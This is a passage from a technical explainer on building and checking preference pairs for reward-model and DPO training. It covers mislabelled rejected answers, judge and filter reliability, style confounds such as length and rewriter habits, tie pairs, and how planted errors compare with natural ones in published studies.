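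- For questions about long stories, the judge also saw the story and scored the rejected answer against it. A program then lowered the score if the rejected answer shared less wording with the story than the chosen one did.

By these scores, 85.2% of the 387,287 rejected answers about single facts were correct. About two thirds of the 52,582 rejected answers about stories were also correct. In one story pair, both answers to a multiple-choice question picked option C and gave similar reasons. The rejected answer scored a full 1.0 and differed from the chosen one mainly in length (116 words versus 76).

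The share of rejected answers found to be wrong in the story data depends heavily on the scoring method. Across the 26,291 multiple-choice pairs, about 11% of the rejected answers counted as wrong when judged without the story and about 33% when judged with it. Yamamoto and Kawahara take this to mean that the story lets the judge find errors about motives and causes that it can't find by comparing the two answers. That is plausible, but the method that uses the story also lowers a rejected answer's score if it shares less wording with the story than the chosen answer does. If the judge gives a rejected answer 0.8 but it shares only half as much wording with the story as the chosen answer, its final score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, which counts as wrong even if every statement in it is true.

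The 0.5 cutoff could also hide errors, because an answer that scores 0.6 counts as correct even though the scoring instructions describe answers between 0.3 and 0.6 as having significant factual differences. Few single-fact answers are near the cutoff, and moving it by 0.1 reclassifies at most 0.4% of pairs under the simpler method and 7% under the other. No human checked the scores, and gpt-5-mini had also written the story questions. The proportions are therefore estimates, but even the lowest means most of the labels were false.

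The false labels seem to have done real damage. The table gives the accuracy of three chatbots on questions about facts that change over time. The last column is for Yamamoto and Kawahara's method.

| Chatbot | Rejected answers that were correct | Before DPO | After ordinary DPO | After style-debiased DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.8% | 84.4% | 48.5% | 89.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85.2% | 88.5% | 73.8% | 98.2% |
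| Gemma4-E2B | 26.6% | 68.4% | 67.3% | 91.6% |

Ordinary DPO barely hurt the chatbot whose rejected answers were mostly wrong, but it badly hurt the other two, Qwen and Llama. The share of rejected answers that were correct can't fully explain the difference, since Qwen and Llama had nearly the same share and Qwen lost more than twice as much as Llama. Each result also comes from a single training run.

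#### Dropping the false pairs or turning them round

Dropping every pair whose rejected answer was correct hardly helped when Yamamoto and Kawahara tried it on the story questions. Over nine combinations of filter and training speed, ordinary DPO never beat the starting accuracy of 56.2% by more than 0.6 points. One reason may be that the remaining pairs still differed in style. The rejected answer was longer in at least 98% of the story pairs, so even correctly labelled pairs would have taught the chatbot to be brief.

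Their method instead keeps the pairs with correct rejected answers and swaps the labels, so that the chatbot's own answer becomes the chosen one. If p is the share of pairs whose rejected answer is wrong, each swapped pair gets the weight

w = p / (1 − p)

For the story questions, p is about 0.33 and w about 0.5. Out of every 100 pairs, 33 push the chatbot towards the style of the reference answers with a weight of 1, and 67 push it the other way with a weight of 0.5. If the style difference is about the same in every pair, the two pushes cancel at the start of training. The remaining push comes mostly from the difference between right and wrong facts.

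This raised accuracy on the story questions to 59.2% in the main run and to 58.6% on average over three runs, with a standard deviation of 1.75 points. But the swapped labels are false too, because the chatbot's answer is no better than the reference answer. The chatbot also picked up the longer style, and its average answer to a story question grew from 28 words to 200. On the single-fact questions, 18% of its answers ran past 1,000 words, mostly by repeating a sentence or two.

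Swapping labels would work much less well for deliberately degraded answers. If 92% of the rejected answers really are worse, w is 0.92 / 0.08 = 11.5, so each swapped pair counts more than eleven times as much as an ordinary one. Every good pair swapped because the judge misread it would then do a lot of harm. A builder with only a few pairs of equally good answers can drop them or correctly label them as ties.

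### Ways of checking a pair

*A judge model* can compare answers on any subject, but its errors depend on its input. The gap between 11% and 33% in the story pairs is one example. Another comes from the clinical notes that Fox and colleagues built, where the judges missed omissions far more often than added or altered content.

Whether the judge knows the intended label also matters. CROME's checking prompt labels the rewrite as the degraded answer, whereas Wang and colleagues show their judge two unmarked answers in random order. Telling the judge what the builder removed should help it find an omission, but may also make it more likely to agree with the label. An unmarked comparison is a fairer test, but in Wang and colleagues' first round, the judge was Mixtral, which had also written the answers. A model that misunderstands a question can make the same mistake when it writes the answers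 and when it judges them.

Checking takes many model calls. CROME needs one check for each of about 600,000 rewrites. Wang and colleagues sample 15 judgements for each of 20,582 instructions, or about 309,000 per round of training, for five rounds.

*Comparing with a known answer*, where one exists, takes less work and is more reliable. In a side experiment, Wang and colleagues had a model solve school maths problems several times, then paired a solution that reached the known answer with one that didn't. A program can make that comparison with very little computation. If the problem has no known answer, the builder can have a model solve it several times and treat the most common result as correct, but the label is then only as reliable as the model.

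A judge can compare free-text answers. Yamamoto and Kawahara also had gpt-5-mini grade the trained chatbot's answers against expected ones. On 8,689 questions that named a period, they found 11 cases (0.13%) where gpt-5-mini had accepted an answer that gave the fact for the wrong period. This low rate covers only one type of mistake, and the judge had few chances to make it because the chatbot got most of these questions right.

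*Running code* rarely produces false labels, because a mutant that fails a sound test is worse than the original. But tests miss many real bugs, so this check also discards valid pairs.

*A requirement checklist* replaces the question of which answer is better with several narrower ones, such as whether the answer still suggests a way to spend less. Ren and colleagues found a close match between their labels and human annotation, which is encouraging, but it supports their way of building the pairs more than it supports any later check. A checklist needs about one question per requirement for each answer. It won't catch a flaw that no requirement covers. For example, the 45-watt LED would pass all three items on the bulb list.

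*A human audit* is the best way to find out how good the other checks are, but it is too slow for a whole training set. If a careful reader needs two minutes per pair, reading 10,000 pairs would take 333 hours, while a random sample of 200 would take under 7. If 16 of the 200 were mislabelled, the error rate for the full set would probably lie between 5% and 13%. Any mislabelled pairs among the other 9,800 would remain uncorrected.

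### Two filters that pull in opposite directions

Builders can also filter pairs by whether a model agrees with the label. Wang and colleagues discard a pair if none of the 15 judgements agrees with the intended label. Otherwise, they train on one of the agreeing judgements, chosen at random.

This is a very lenient test. If each judgement has a probability q of agreeing with the label, and the judgements are independent, then

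probability of keeping the pair = 1 − (1 − q)^15

The table compares this rule with a majority vote, which Wang and colleagues don't use for filtering:

| Chance that one judgement agrees | Kept if any of 15 agrees | Kept if at least 8 of 15 agree |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 54% | Under 0.1% |
| 20% | 96% | 0.4% |
| 40% | Over 99.9% | 21% |
| 80% | Over 99.9% | 99.6% |

Suppose a changed-instruction answer is really the better of the two, and the judge recognises this four times out of five. The pair still has a 96% chance of staying in the training set, along with a judgement that argues for the wrong answer. A majority vote would almost certainly remove it. But a majority vote would also remove a correctly labelled pair that the judge gets right only one time in five, and those hard pairs may be the most useful for training. (Real judgements from one model are not independent, so the true figures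 would be less extreme.)

Wang and colleagues expect the training set to grow each round, as a better judge produces more judgements that agree with the labels. But this growth is weak evidence that the labels are right, because each new judge was trained on the same labels.

CROME goes the other way. Srivastava and colleagues train a baseline reward model on the original data, use it to estimate the probability that the chosen answer is better, and keep a degraded pair only if

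|estimated probability − 1| > 0.2

The filter therefore drops every pair that the baseline ranks as intended with at least 80% confidence. It keeps the rest, including pairs that the baseline gets wrong. For example, it keeps a bulb pair if the baseline gives the good answer a 10% or 75% chance of being better, but drops the pair if that chance is 90%.

#### What happens to the label errors

An example with invented figures shows the effect of each approach. Suppose a builder has 10,000 pairs and 8% are mislabelled, meaning that the rejected answer is the better one. A baseline model picks the better answer 85% of the time, whether or not the label is correct. When it is right about a mislabelled pair, it disagrees with the label.

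| Pairs | Correctly labelled | Mislabelled | Total | Share mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9,200 | 800 | 10,000 | 8% |
| Baseline agrees with the label | 7,820 | 120 | 7,940 | 1.5% |
| Baseline disagrees with the label | 1,380 | 680 | 2,060 | 33% |

If the builder keeps only the pairs where the baseline agrees with the label, most of the errors are removed, but so are 1,380 correctly labelled pairs that the baseline got wrong. Keeping only the disagreements retains those pairs, but a third of the remaining labels are false. The baseline disagrees with a label either because the pair is hard or because the label is wrong, and the builder can't tell which from the disagreement alone.

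Neither published method is as strict as this. Wang and colleagues' rule lets through far more errors than the row of agreements suggests, because it needs only one favourable judgement out of 15. CROME's filter also keeps low-confidence agreements, which lower the share of errors. If a quarter of the agreements fell below 80% confidence and had the usual 1.5% error rate, CROME's filter would keep 4,045 pairs, with about 18% mislabelled, still more than twice the original rate.

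This is why CROME also needs to verify its rewrites. If the check caught three quarters of the mislabelled pairs and rejected no correctly labelled ones, only 200 errors would reach the confidence filter. The baseline would disagree with the label on 170 of those and on the same 1,380 hard pairs, so the share of errors among the disagreements would fall from 33% to 11%. CROME runs the check first. Running the confidence filter first would keep the same pairs and leave fewer rewrites to check.

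Together, the two steps remove most of the new pairs. Srivastava and colleagues generate about eleven new pairs for each original, including tie pairs, but their final training set is only about 3.5 times the size of the original, which implies that roughly 150,000 of 660,000 new pairs remain.

The harm from the remaining label errors depends on how they are distributed. If they are scattered at random among pairs that look alike to the reward model, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when σ(gap) equals the share of correct labels, where the gap is the better answer's score minus the worse answer's. That gap is 2.44 when 8% of the labels are wrong and 0.71 when 33% are wrong, so the better answer still scores higher in both cases. Errors with a common cause are more dangerous. If a program keeps deleting sentences that readers didn't need, most of the labels on those pairs are wrong, and the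 reward model learns to prefer padding.

A builder should audit the pairs that remain after filtering, because a sample taken before filtering would show 8% errors even if a third of the final labels were wrong.

A person can also check the pairs where the baseline disagrees with the label. In the invented example, reading all 2,060 of them at two minutes each would take about 69 hours. Removing the 680 errors found there would leave 9,320 pairs, including the 1,380 hard ones, and 1.3% of the remaining pairs would be mislabelled.

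## Whether the style really stays the same

A reward model can learn the wrong feature from a correctly labelled pair. Deleting the LED sentence from the bulb answer also cuts it from 41 words to 26, so the model can rank the pair by length rather than by whether the advice is there.

The drop in length is an off-target change, meaning a difference between the two answers beyond the flaw that the builder wanted. In a single pair it hardly matters. But each technique tends to repeat the same off-target changes across a whole dataset:

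| Technique | Usual off-target change | In the bulb answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted corruption | Smoother wording, tidier layout | "The bulb uses" becomes "The bulb consumes approximately" |
| Deletion | Fewer words, loose references | 26 words instead of 41 |
| Truncation | Fewer words, no proper ending | The text stops at "9 kWh" |
| Changed-instruction answer | Different vocabulary | "Over a year" replaces "over 30 days" |
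| Rule-based edit | Visible seams | "An halogen bulb" |

These tendencies follow from how the techniques work. How strong they are in a particular dataset is something the builder has to measure.

### The rewriter's habits

With prompted corruption, a reward model can also learn to recognise the rewriter if only the rejected answers are rewrites. This can happen even without a large change in length or tone, because many small habits of phrasing and punctuation can together be enough to identify the rewriter.

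Telling the rewriter to leave everything else alone doesn't prevent this. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o that instruction, and it corrected spelling mistakes anyway. One film review began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". GPT-4o only had to make it start with a consonant, but it also fixed the spelling, returning text that began "Great to see some of my favorite stars", and a reward model's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Srivastava and colleagues mention that rewriting can also add formality and lose HTML tags.

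In a degraded pair, this kind of tidying gives the rejected answer better spelling as well as the flaw, which pushes the reward model somewhat toward preferring typos. The effect should be weaker if the same language model also wrote the original answers, since their style would already be closer to its own.

### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues wanted to measure, rather than build training data, how much a single attribute, such as length or a positive tone, changes a reward model's score. Subtracting the average score of short answers from that of long ones can mislead, because long answers may also contain better information. Comparing each answer with a rewritten copy removes that problem but introduces the rewriter's stylistic tendencies.

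Their solution is to rewrite the copy again, restoring the original attribute, and to compare the two rewrites with each other. If Re(y, 1) is a rewrite of answer y that has the attribute and Re(y, 0) is one that lacks it, the estimated effect for one answer is

r(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − r(Re(y, 0)), if y had the attribute to begin with

r(Re(y, 1)) − r(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)), if it did not

RATE averages these differences over all the answers. In the film review, the attribute is starting with a vowel. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, which would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score. The second rewrite begins with "It" again but keeps the clean spelling, and it also scores −5.6, so RATE gives an effect of 0.

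The cancellation assumes that the off-target changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of everything else. Reber and colleagues prove that under these assumptions the estimate is right on average and converges to the true effect as the number of answers grows.

They also ran two tests with good reason to expect an effect near zero. In the first, they added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. As they added more, the simple average and the single-rewrite estimate both drifted further from zero, while RATE stayed close to it. The second test used a model that classifies reviews as positive or negative, so its scores shouldn't depend on length. They drew samples of 9,374 reviews in which long reviews were increasingly likely to be positive. The simple average again reflected the correlation, the single-rewrite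 estimate drifted slightly, and RATE barely moved.

On established reward models, the simple average gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and a smaller one for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mostly an artefact of careless measurement. That seems too strong as a general conclusion, because reward models often pick the showier wrong answer when the content is otherwise matched. Still, these results are a good reason to distrust raw correlations between length and score.

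Park and colleagues had trained one of the models to resist several biases. By RATE's estimate, it had improved less on length than the simple average suggested, and it may have begun to penalise complexity.

#### Using the idea for training pairs

A builder can apply the same trick to the pairs themselves. For the bulb answer, one call to a language model changes the LED to 45 watts, and a second call corrects the advice in that damaged copy. The corrected copy then replaces the original as the chosen answer. The language model has now rewritten both answers, so its spelling and phrasing no longer identify the rejected one.

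Making the corrected copy takes one more call per pair. Reber and colleagues paid roughly $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice, so the price is modest for short texts. The corrected copy may still contain the flaw, but the builder can check by comparing it with the original.

The first assumption is the weak point. A model probably leaves different traces when it damages an answer than when it repairs one. The damaged copy may be vaguer or more hesitant, and the repaired copy may include extra explanation. Rewriting twice removes the habits common to both tasks but not those specific to each.

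### Separating content from length

Length doesn't cancel in this way, because damaging an answer often shortens it and repairing it lengthens it again. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) controls length directly with two kinds of edited answer.

A *length-fixed* edit changes the content but keeps the length. The editing model might remove a detail and elaborate elsewhere, or substitute different information. A *content-fixed* edit changes the length without changing the meaning, by adding or removing filler, repeating or pruning sentences, or paraphrasing.

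Kim and colleagues sort the answers by number of tokens and divide them into five groups, from very short to very long. Two answers count as the same length if they fall in the same group. A separate classifier checks whether the meaning stayed the same.

They first use the content-fixed edits to find pairs where length drove a reward model's choice. Suppose answer A gives a cost of $18.00 for the bulb and surrounds it with three sentences about household energy, while B is the good 41-word answer. The reward model prefers A. The procedure then goes as follows:

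1. Make several versions of A and of B with the same content but a different length.
2. Compare each version with the unedited other answer.
3. Calculate the flip ratio, which is the share of these comparisons in which the reward model reverses its preference.
4. Flag the pair if the ratio is above 0.5.

With three versions of each answer there are six comparisons, so it takes four reversals to flag the pair.

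To make a new training pair from a flagged one, Kim and colleagues shorten A to the length of B without changing its content, and label B as better. They also add a pair in which A is labeled better than a copy of itself that has the same length but worse content. Trained on these pairs, the reward model should rank B highest, then A at either length, then the damaged copy of A.

Kim and colleagues report that the retrained reward models made substantially fewer errors caused by length and did as well or better on standard tests. Chatbots trained against them wrote shorter answers on average, and these answers got higher ratings for informativeness and relevance.

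The method assumes that any preference between two equally long answers reflects their content. This is doubtful because tone, layout and confidence can still differ, and some of the content-fixed edits deliberately change the format. The new label also comes from the same reward model whose bias is in question. If that model scores B higher at equal length because B has a list, training on the relabelled pair reinforces the bias toward lists. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they assume content and length can be cleanly separated, and suggest extending the method to factors such as tone.

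Five groups are also rather coarse. If one ran from 200 to 300 tokens, an answer of 205 tokens would count as matching one of 295. A reward model could still learn from that difference if the rejected answer were usually the shorter one, so comparing lengths within each pair is safer.

When the damage has shortened the rejected answer, trimming harmless words from the chosen one is often cleaner than padding the rejected one.

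### Degrading one side and upgrading the other

CROME's upgrades of rejected answers deal with the rewriter's habits in another way, because a rewrite then wins some pairs and loses others.

The number of degradations and upgrades must still balance after filtering. If 6,000 degradations and 3,000 upgrades were left, the rewrite would lose in two thirds of the pairs, and the reward model could again beat chance just by recognising the rewriter's style.

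Balancing also doesn't help with changes that reverse with the direction of the edit, such as changes in length. Degrading completeness usually shortens the rejected answer, and upgrading completeness usually lengthens the chosen one. The upgrades therefore hide who wrote the text but reinforce the preference for length. In CROME's global-warming example, the degrading edit cut the good answer by more than half, and the upgrading edit lengthened the weaker answer from 64 words to 107.

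CROME still didn't have an obvious length problem. On RewardBench pairs where the right answer was at least 20 tokens shorter, its reward model picked the right one 83% of the time, compared with 69% for *RRM*. But edits for conciseness work against a preference for longer answers, and CROME also uses tie pairs, so we can't tell from this result which ingredient is responsible.

### Tie pairs

Tie pairs need a loss of their own. If Δ is the difference between the two answers' scores, the one that Srivastava and colleagues describe is

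tie loss = −½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

This is half the total loss on a pair used in both directions, so it too is lowest when Δ is 0. The strength of the correction is σ(Δ) − 0.5, so a tie pair has no effect on a model that already scores the two answers equally. The combined loss in the paper has an extra minus sign, evidently a misprint, which would push the scores of tied answers apart. Tie pairs and ordinary pairs get equal weight in training.

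The difficulty is finding two answers that differ in style and are truly equal in quality.

#### Answers to an unrelated question

CROME's main solution is to keep both answers and replace the question. One of its examples pairs two answers about the themes of *The Chances*, an English Renaissance comedy, with a question about the difference between RS232 and RS485, two standards for connecting electronic devices. Neither answer helps with that question, so if the reward model still scores one higher, it must be responding to something other than how well the answer serves the question.

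*RRM* makes similar ties from borrowed answers, but CROME also reuses its own degraded and upgraded pairs. For example, a pair might consist of the full bulb answer and the copy without the LED sentence. Under the bulb question, the 41-word answer beats the 26-word one, which rewards both the advice and the length. The same two answers tie under the question about basil, so training corrects the model if it scores the longer one higher. The builder doesn't have to know what the edit's side effects are, because the tie contains exactly those side effects.

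As in *RRM*, the confidence filter drops any of these ties where the baseline reward model has no clear preference. The remaining ties are more useful because they involve features the baseline already responds to.

But a reward model can satisfy every one of these ties and still reward style. Imagine that it calculates

score = relevance × (correctness + style)

Under an unrelated question, both answers have a relevance of 0, so they score 0 and tie, but under the right question relevance is 1 and style counts in full. Srivastava and colleagues come close to describing this when they explain that the ties teach a model to reward bullet points only if the content is relevant, which still leaves a reward for bullet points in relevant answers.

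The ties also remove differences in content. When the question is about basil, it seems fair to tie the answer recommending a 9-watt LED with the one recommending 45 watts. But if one of the answers said it was safe to change a bulb with wet hands, most people would call it worse whatever the question was.

#### Paraphrases and content-aligned answers

The alternatives keep the original question, which closes that loophole. A *paraphrase* tie pairs an answer with a language model's rewording of it. Srivastava and colleagues object that rewording can accidentally change the content, which makes the tie label false, and that paraphrases don't cover the variety of styles that a reward model has to score in use.

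To make a *content-aligned* tie, the language model takes a preference pair, lists how the two answers differ in content, and rewrites the rejected answer so that its content matches the chosen one's but its style stays the same. If the rejected answer to the bulb question were "About $18. Use it less.", the aligned version might be "$1.80: 0.06 kW × 5 × 30 × $0.20. Fit a 9-watt LED, save 85%." The aligned version should tie with the chosen 41-word answer, which teaches the reward model that being curt doesn't matter. The same method can restore a degraded answer and tie it with the original.

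The match is never perfect, so some of these ties are false as well. Some of the style changes with the content. The aligned bulb answer, for example, is much longer than the one it came from, so the two tied answers differ less in length than the original two did.

Srivastava and colleagues trained one reward model with each kind of tie and another with no ties. The table shows each model's gain over *RRM*, in percentage points, on RewardBench and on their reconstruction of reWordBench, which consists of RewardBench pairs with mostly harmless changes.

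| Tie pairs added to CROME's other data | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | +3.5 | +9.2 |
| Unrelated question | +5.4 | +8.1 |
| Paraphrase | +3.3 | +9.9 |
| Content-aligned | +3.4 | +12.5 |
| Equal parts unrelated question and content-aligned | +4.6 | +11.3 |

These figures don't support the paper's claim that every kind of tie beat training without ties. Paraphrase and content-aligned ties made almost no difference on RewardBench. Unrelated-question ties gave the best RewardBench result, almost entirely because of the benchmark's hard chat questions, but did slightly worse than no ties on reWordBench. The reWordBench result counts against a method meant to make a reward model ignore style, though one would expect it if the model had learned to ignore style only in irrelevant answers.

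A builder who is mainly worried about style seems better off with the content-aligned ties or the mixture, which came second on both tests.

### Testing the answers without the question

Before training a reward model, a builder can check for leftover style signals by testing whether a simple classifier can still pick out the rejected answers when the instruction is hidden.

1. Set aside a fifth of the instructions, together with all their answers. If one original answer appears in several pairs, those pairs must stay together.
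2. Train a classifier on the remaining answers to predict whether each one is chosen or rejected.
3. In each pair set aside, take the answer that the classifier rates as more likely to be rejected, and count how often that guess is right.

Guessing gives 50%. With 1,000 test pairs, chance alone will seldom produce more than about 53%.

The builder should run the test twice, first with a classifier trained only on surface measurements and then with one trained on the whole answer. The surface measurements can include the number of words, lines, list items and hedging phrases, and whether the text ends with a full stop. If the first classifier gets 85%, the builder has a style problem and can find which measurement is responsible by removing them one at a time.

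A test on the whole dataset can miss style differences that cancel out. If completeness edits shorten the rejected answer and conciseness edits lengthen it, length may not predict which answer was rejected across the dataset, but may predict it almost perfectly within each group. A reward model that can tell the groups apart could still use length to choose between answers. The builder should therefore repeat the test for each technique and each kind of flaw.

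A high score from the second classifier is harder to interpret, because some flaws are visible without the question:

| Kind of loss | Can a reader see it without the instruction? |
|---|---|
| False fact | Yes, with the right knowledge |
| Faulty reasoning | Yes, by checking the steps |
| Omission | Only if it leaves a gap in what remains |
| Unfinished answer | Yes, if the text breaks off |
| Mismatch with the instruction | Usually not |
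| Incoherence | Yes |

A reader can recognize some errors without seeing the question, such as a claim that the capital of France is Lyon or that 0.06 × 5 is 0.5. A classifier that detects such errors is detecting the flaw itself, so removing every signal it used would also remove the flaw.

For changed-instruction answers, the classifier should score close to 50%, especially if the builder uses each pair in both directions. The builder still needs to check word overlap with the question separately. The classifier also shouldn't be able to detect a missing LED tip, because the shorter answer reads as complete. If it does, it is probably relying on word count.

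For false facts, the builder can compare classifiers of different strength. A classifier that uses only word counts and common letter patterns has no information about how much power an LED uses. If it detects the 45-watt answers as often as a large language model does, the edits have made the false answers recognizable from surface patterns alone.

A more direct check is to have the same language model reword some good answers without damaging them, much as Ryan and colleagues did for their control group, and run the trained classifier on the results. If the classifier labels most of them as rejected, it has learned to recognise the language model's rewording, and a reward model trained on the same pairs could learn to do so too.

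## Whether manufactured flaws match the flaws models make

A pair of answers can have the right label and matching styles and still be poor training material if chatbots rarely make the kind of error it contains. A program can swap the wattage in any number of answers about light bulbs, but a chatbot meant to answer well is more likely to go wrong because of something false it learned or a misreading. These errors may look quite different from planted ones.

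Some people expect a mismatch between planted and natural errors to matter little. They reason that rejecting the 45-watt LED requires rough knowledge of how much power an LED uses, which should help with LED mistakes of any origin. Others expect the reward model to learn signs that an error was planted, such as one odd word in an otherwise polished paragraph. The model would do well on new planted errors in either case, so only a test on natural errors can show which view is right.

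### Training on one kind, testing on the other

Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, ran this test with detectors that judge whether a summary agrees with its news article. They made one set of flawed summaries by swapping names, numbers and pronouns according to FactCC's rules. For the other set, they had a language model paraphrase good summaries and kept the tenth-ranked paraphrase of each, assuming that low-ranked paraphrases contain more mistakes.

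The test summaries came from real summarisation systems and two collections. Summaries in the CNN/Daily Mail collection stay close to the article's wording. Those in XSum squeeze a BBC article into one sentence, which leaves more room for invention. The table gives the accuracy of the best detector in each case, with true and false summaries weighted equally, so guessing gets 50%:

| Training data | CNN/Daily Mail | XSum |
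|---|---|---|
| Errors made by rules | 76.7% | 53.6% |
| Low-ranked paraphrases | 72.1% | 54.2% |
| 2,000 XSum summaries labelled by people | 55.9% | 78.7% |

On planted errors held back from training, the detectors in the first two rows scored over 90%. If 50% counts as no skill at all, a rough measure of how much skill carried over is

share carried over = (accuracy on natural errors − 50) / (accuracy on planted errors − 50)

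For the rule-made errors, that is at most two thirds on CNN/Daily Mail and under a tenth on XSum.

Goyal and Durrett also sorted the errors by hand, which helps explain the difference. In 100 XSum summaries from one system, 60% of the errors were invented information. Only 14% of the CNN/Daily Mail summaries had errors, mostly garbled events from merging or shortening sentences. One summary put two Delaware boys "in critical condition at the U.S. Virgin Islands", but they were in hospital after a trip there. No name in that sentence is wrong, so a rule that swaps names would not produce it. The rules produced false events almost entirely by swapping pronouns.

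A language model wrote the errors in the low-ranked paraphrases, yet they were no better as training data than the swaps, which complicates the pessimists' case. The detector trained on natural errors in labelled XSum summaries also did far worse on CNN/Daily Mail than the one trained on rule-made errors. Matching the kinds of errors found in the answers to be scored seems to matter more than who or what made the training errors.

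The human labels also had the advantage of showing which words were wrong. A detector that used this information scored 78.7% on XSum, compared with 65.6% for one that saw only a verdict on each summary. A program that plants errors records their location too, but with rule-made errors the detector that used the locations scored only 51.2%, so precise labels are of little use when the errors are unlike those models make.

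Accuracy on planted errors can be a poor guide to when to stop training. In Goyal and Durrett's runs, accuracy on held-out planted errors stayed constant while accuracy on real CNN/Daily Mail summaries fluctuated widely.

The detectors were small models from 2021, with much less knowledge of the world than a current reward model. But newer evidence from code supports the same conclusion, since what Ribeiro and colleagues learned from mutated programs did not carry over to programs written by models. However, FactCC did much better than guessing on real summaries after training only on planted errors, so such training can help a model detect natural errors. None of these experiments trained a reward model on planted errors and tested it on natural ones, so the size of the gap for reward models remains uncertain.

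### A test with both kinds of error

*RM-Bench* contains both planted and natural errors. For its chat questions, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o insert a factual error into one of its own good answers. To overcome the model's reluctance to write falsehoods, they included 23 examples of corrupted sentences in its prompt. Each example contains a description of the error, the corrupted sentence and a list of the words that make it wrong. One adds a "middle cruciate ligament" to the human knee, and another lists Ubuntu, an operating system, among web browsers.

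People then checked that the good answer was correct and that the bad one contained the error, and dropped the question if either check failed. Of 519 questions, only 129 appear in the final count, though the paper's text gives 183.

The 529 maths pairs and 228 code pairs contain no planted errors. GPT-4o answered each problem several times with some randomness, and a program paired an answer that passed the check with one that failed.

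One of the code pairs shows how a natural error can differ from a manufactured one. The task is to round a number to the nearest integer, with halves going away from zero, so 14.5 should become 15. The wrong solution uses Python's built-in rounding function, which turns 14.5 into 14. In the longer version of the answer, GPT-4o says that this function rounds halves away from zero, "which matches the requirement". The code and the explanation therefore share the same mistake, whereas a rule that swaps an operator in the correct program would probably leave the explanation inconsistent with the code.

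The safety questions use a third source of bad answers. For questions that only sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, the bad answer is a refusal GPT-4o writes under over-cautious instructions. For harmful requests, an uncensored model writes the bad answer.

Liu and colleagues then had GPT-4o make plainer versions of each answer, first by removing the formatting and then by summarising. Each question has three styles of right answer and three of wrong answer, which makes nine comparisons.

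The 20 best reward models tested in October 2024 averaged 64% accuracy on chat, where the errors were planted, and 60% on maths and 54% on code, where the errors were natural. These averages can't show that natural errors are harder to spot, because the subjects differ too. But the model with the highest chat score, 78.6%, got only 52.3% on maths and 49.6% on code, so a model can be good at spotting planted factual errors and still be close to guessing on natural errors in reasoning.

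Even a separate score for correctness may not reliably distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Liu and colleagues tested a 340-billion-parameter NVIDIA reward model that scores correctness and verbosity separately. Its correctness scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily on maths and code, and were clearly separated only on the safety questions.

In *RM-Bench*, answer lengths suggest that planting errors holds style less constant than having the same model attempt a problem twice, even though the planted-error answer starts as a copy of the good one. In the two detailed styles, the wrong chat answers, which had planted errors, were on average about 16% longer than the right ones. The difference was under 1% for maths and code, where the same model wrote both answers in the same way. These are averages, though, and two separate attempts at a problem can still differ in many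 other ways.

One result suggests that tests built from subtle flaws measure something useful. Reward models' scores on *RM-Bench* had a correlation of 0.55 with the performance of chatbots trained against them, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. But the comparison covered only four reward models, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The benchmark also mixes planted errors with others, so the the correlation can't be attributed to the planted ones.

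### Which planted flaws judges miss

Builders can also choose which flaws to plant by studying how chatbots fail. Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) did this to test judge models in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*. Their checklist, FBI, has 22 kinds of damage, which graduate students based on known failures of language models, and a control group of harmless edits.

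GPT-4-Turbo answered 500 prompts, then rewrote the answers to introduce flaws, following separate instructions for each kind, and explained its changes. The researchers read a quarter of the rewrites in each category and revised the instructions until they were satisfied.

Then 17 graduate students reviewed all the rewrites with the changes highlighted, and accepted a rewrite only if it deserved a lower score than the original. The review was needed because GPT-4-Turbo sometimes did the wrong kind of damage or described an error it had never put into the answer. The students corrected failed rewrites by hand and moved harmless ones to the control group, which also includes paraphrases by Gemini 1.5 Pro. This produced 1,884 damaged answers and 516 harmless edits.

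Doddapaneni and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo as the main judge, in three set-ups. When it scored answers one at a time, it missed a flaw if the damaged answer's score was no lower than the original's. When it compared the two answers, it missed the flaw unless it picked the original in both orders. When it had the original as a reference, it missed the flaw only if it gave the damaged answer a perfect score. The table gives the share of flaws missed:

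| Ability | Kinds of damage | Scored alone | Compared | With reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form writing | Grammar, spelling, consistency, chronology, coherence, comprehensiveness | 57% | 64% | 26% |
| Factual accuracy | Similar but wrong fact, wrong name, added falsehood, wrong number, negated fact, missing fact | 54% | 42% | 11% |
| Instruction following | Doing too little, doing too much, ignoring the format, ignoring a required order, false assumptions | 57% | 61% | 49% |
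| Reasoning | Calculation, miscopied number, wrong final answer, wrong units, wrong formula | 25% | 32% | 4% |

The differences between kinds of damage were even larger. When GPT-4-Turbo scored answers one at a time, it missed 85% of the false assumptions about the instruction, 80% of the spelling mistakes, 75% of the chronology errors and 64% of the missing facts, but only 10% of the coherence flaws and 14% of the miscopied numbers. When it compared answers, it missed 98% of the false assumptions, 98% of the violations of a required order and 87% of the missing facts.

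Of the 81 pairs in which the damaged answer added false assumptions, GPT-4-Turbo preferred the damaged answer in 65 and the original in 2. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the same instructions, preferred the damaged answer in 20 and the original in 25. The result therefore depended partly on the judge, but reasonable readers may also disagree about whether adding assumptions makes an answer worse.

Some of the other misses are also less serious than they look. A spelling mistake in a long answer may not be worth a whole point, and a coarse scale can't show a smaller penalty. Sometimes the judge's written explanation mentioned a problem but the score stayed the same. Counting those cases as detected would lower the miss rate from 57% to 51% for long-form writing and from 57% to 48% for instruction following.

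GPT-4-Turbo changed its score for 29% of the harmless control edits when it scored each one on its own. It lowered its score for only about 43% of the flaws in long-form writing, so a fair part of that apparent detection may be noise.

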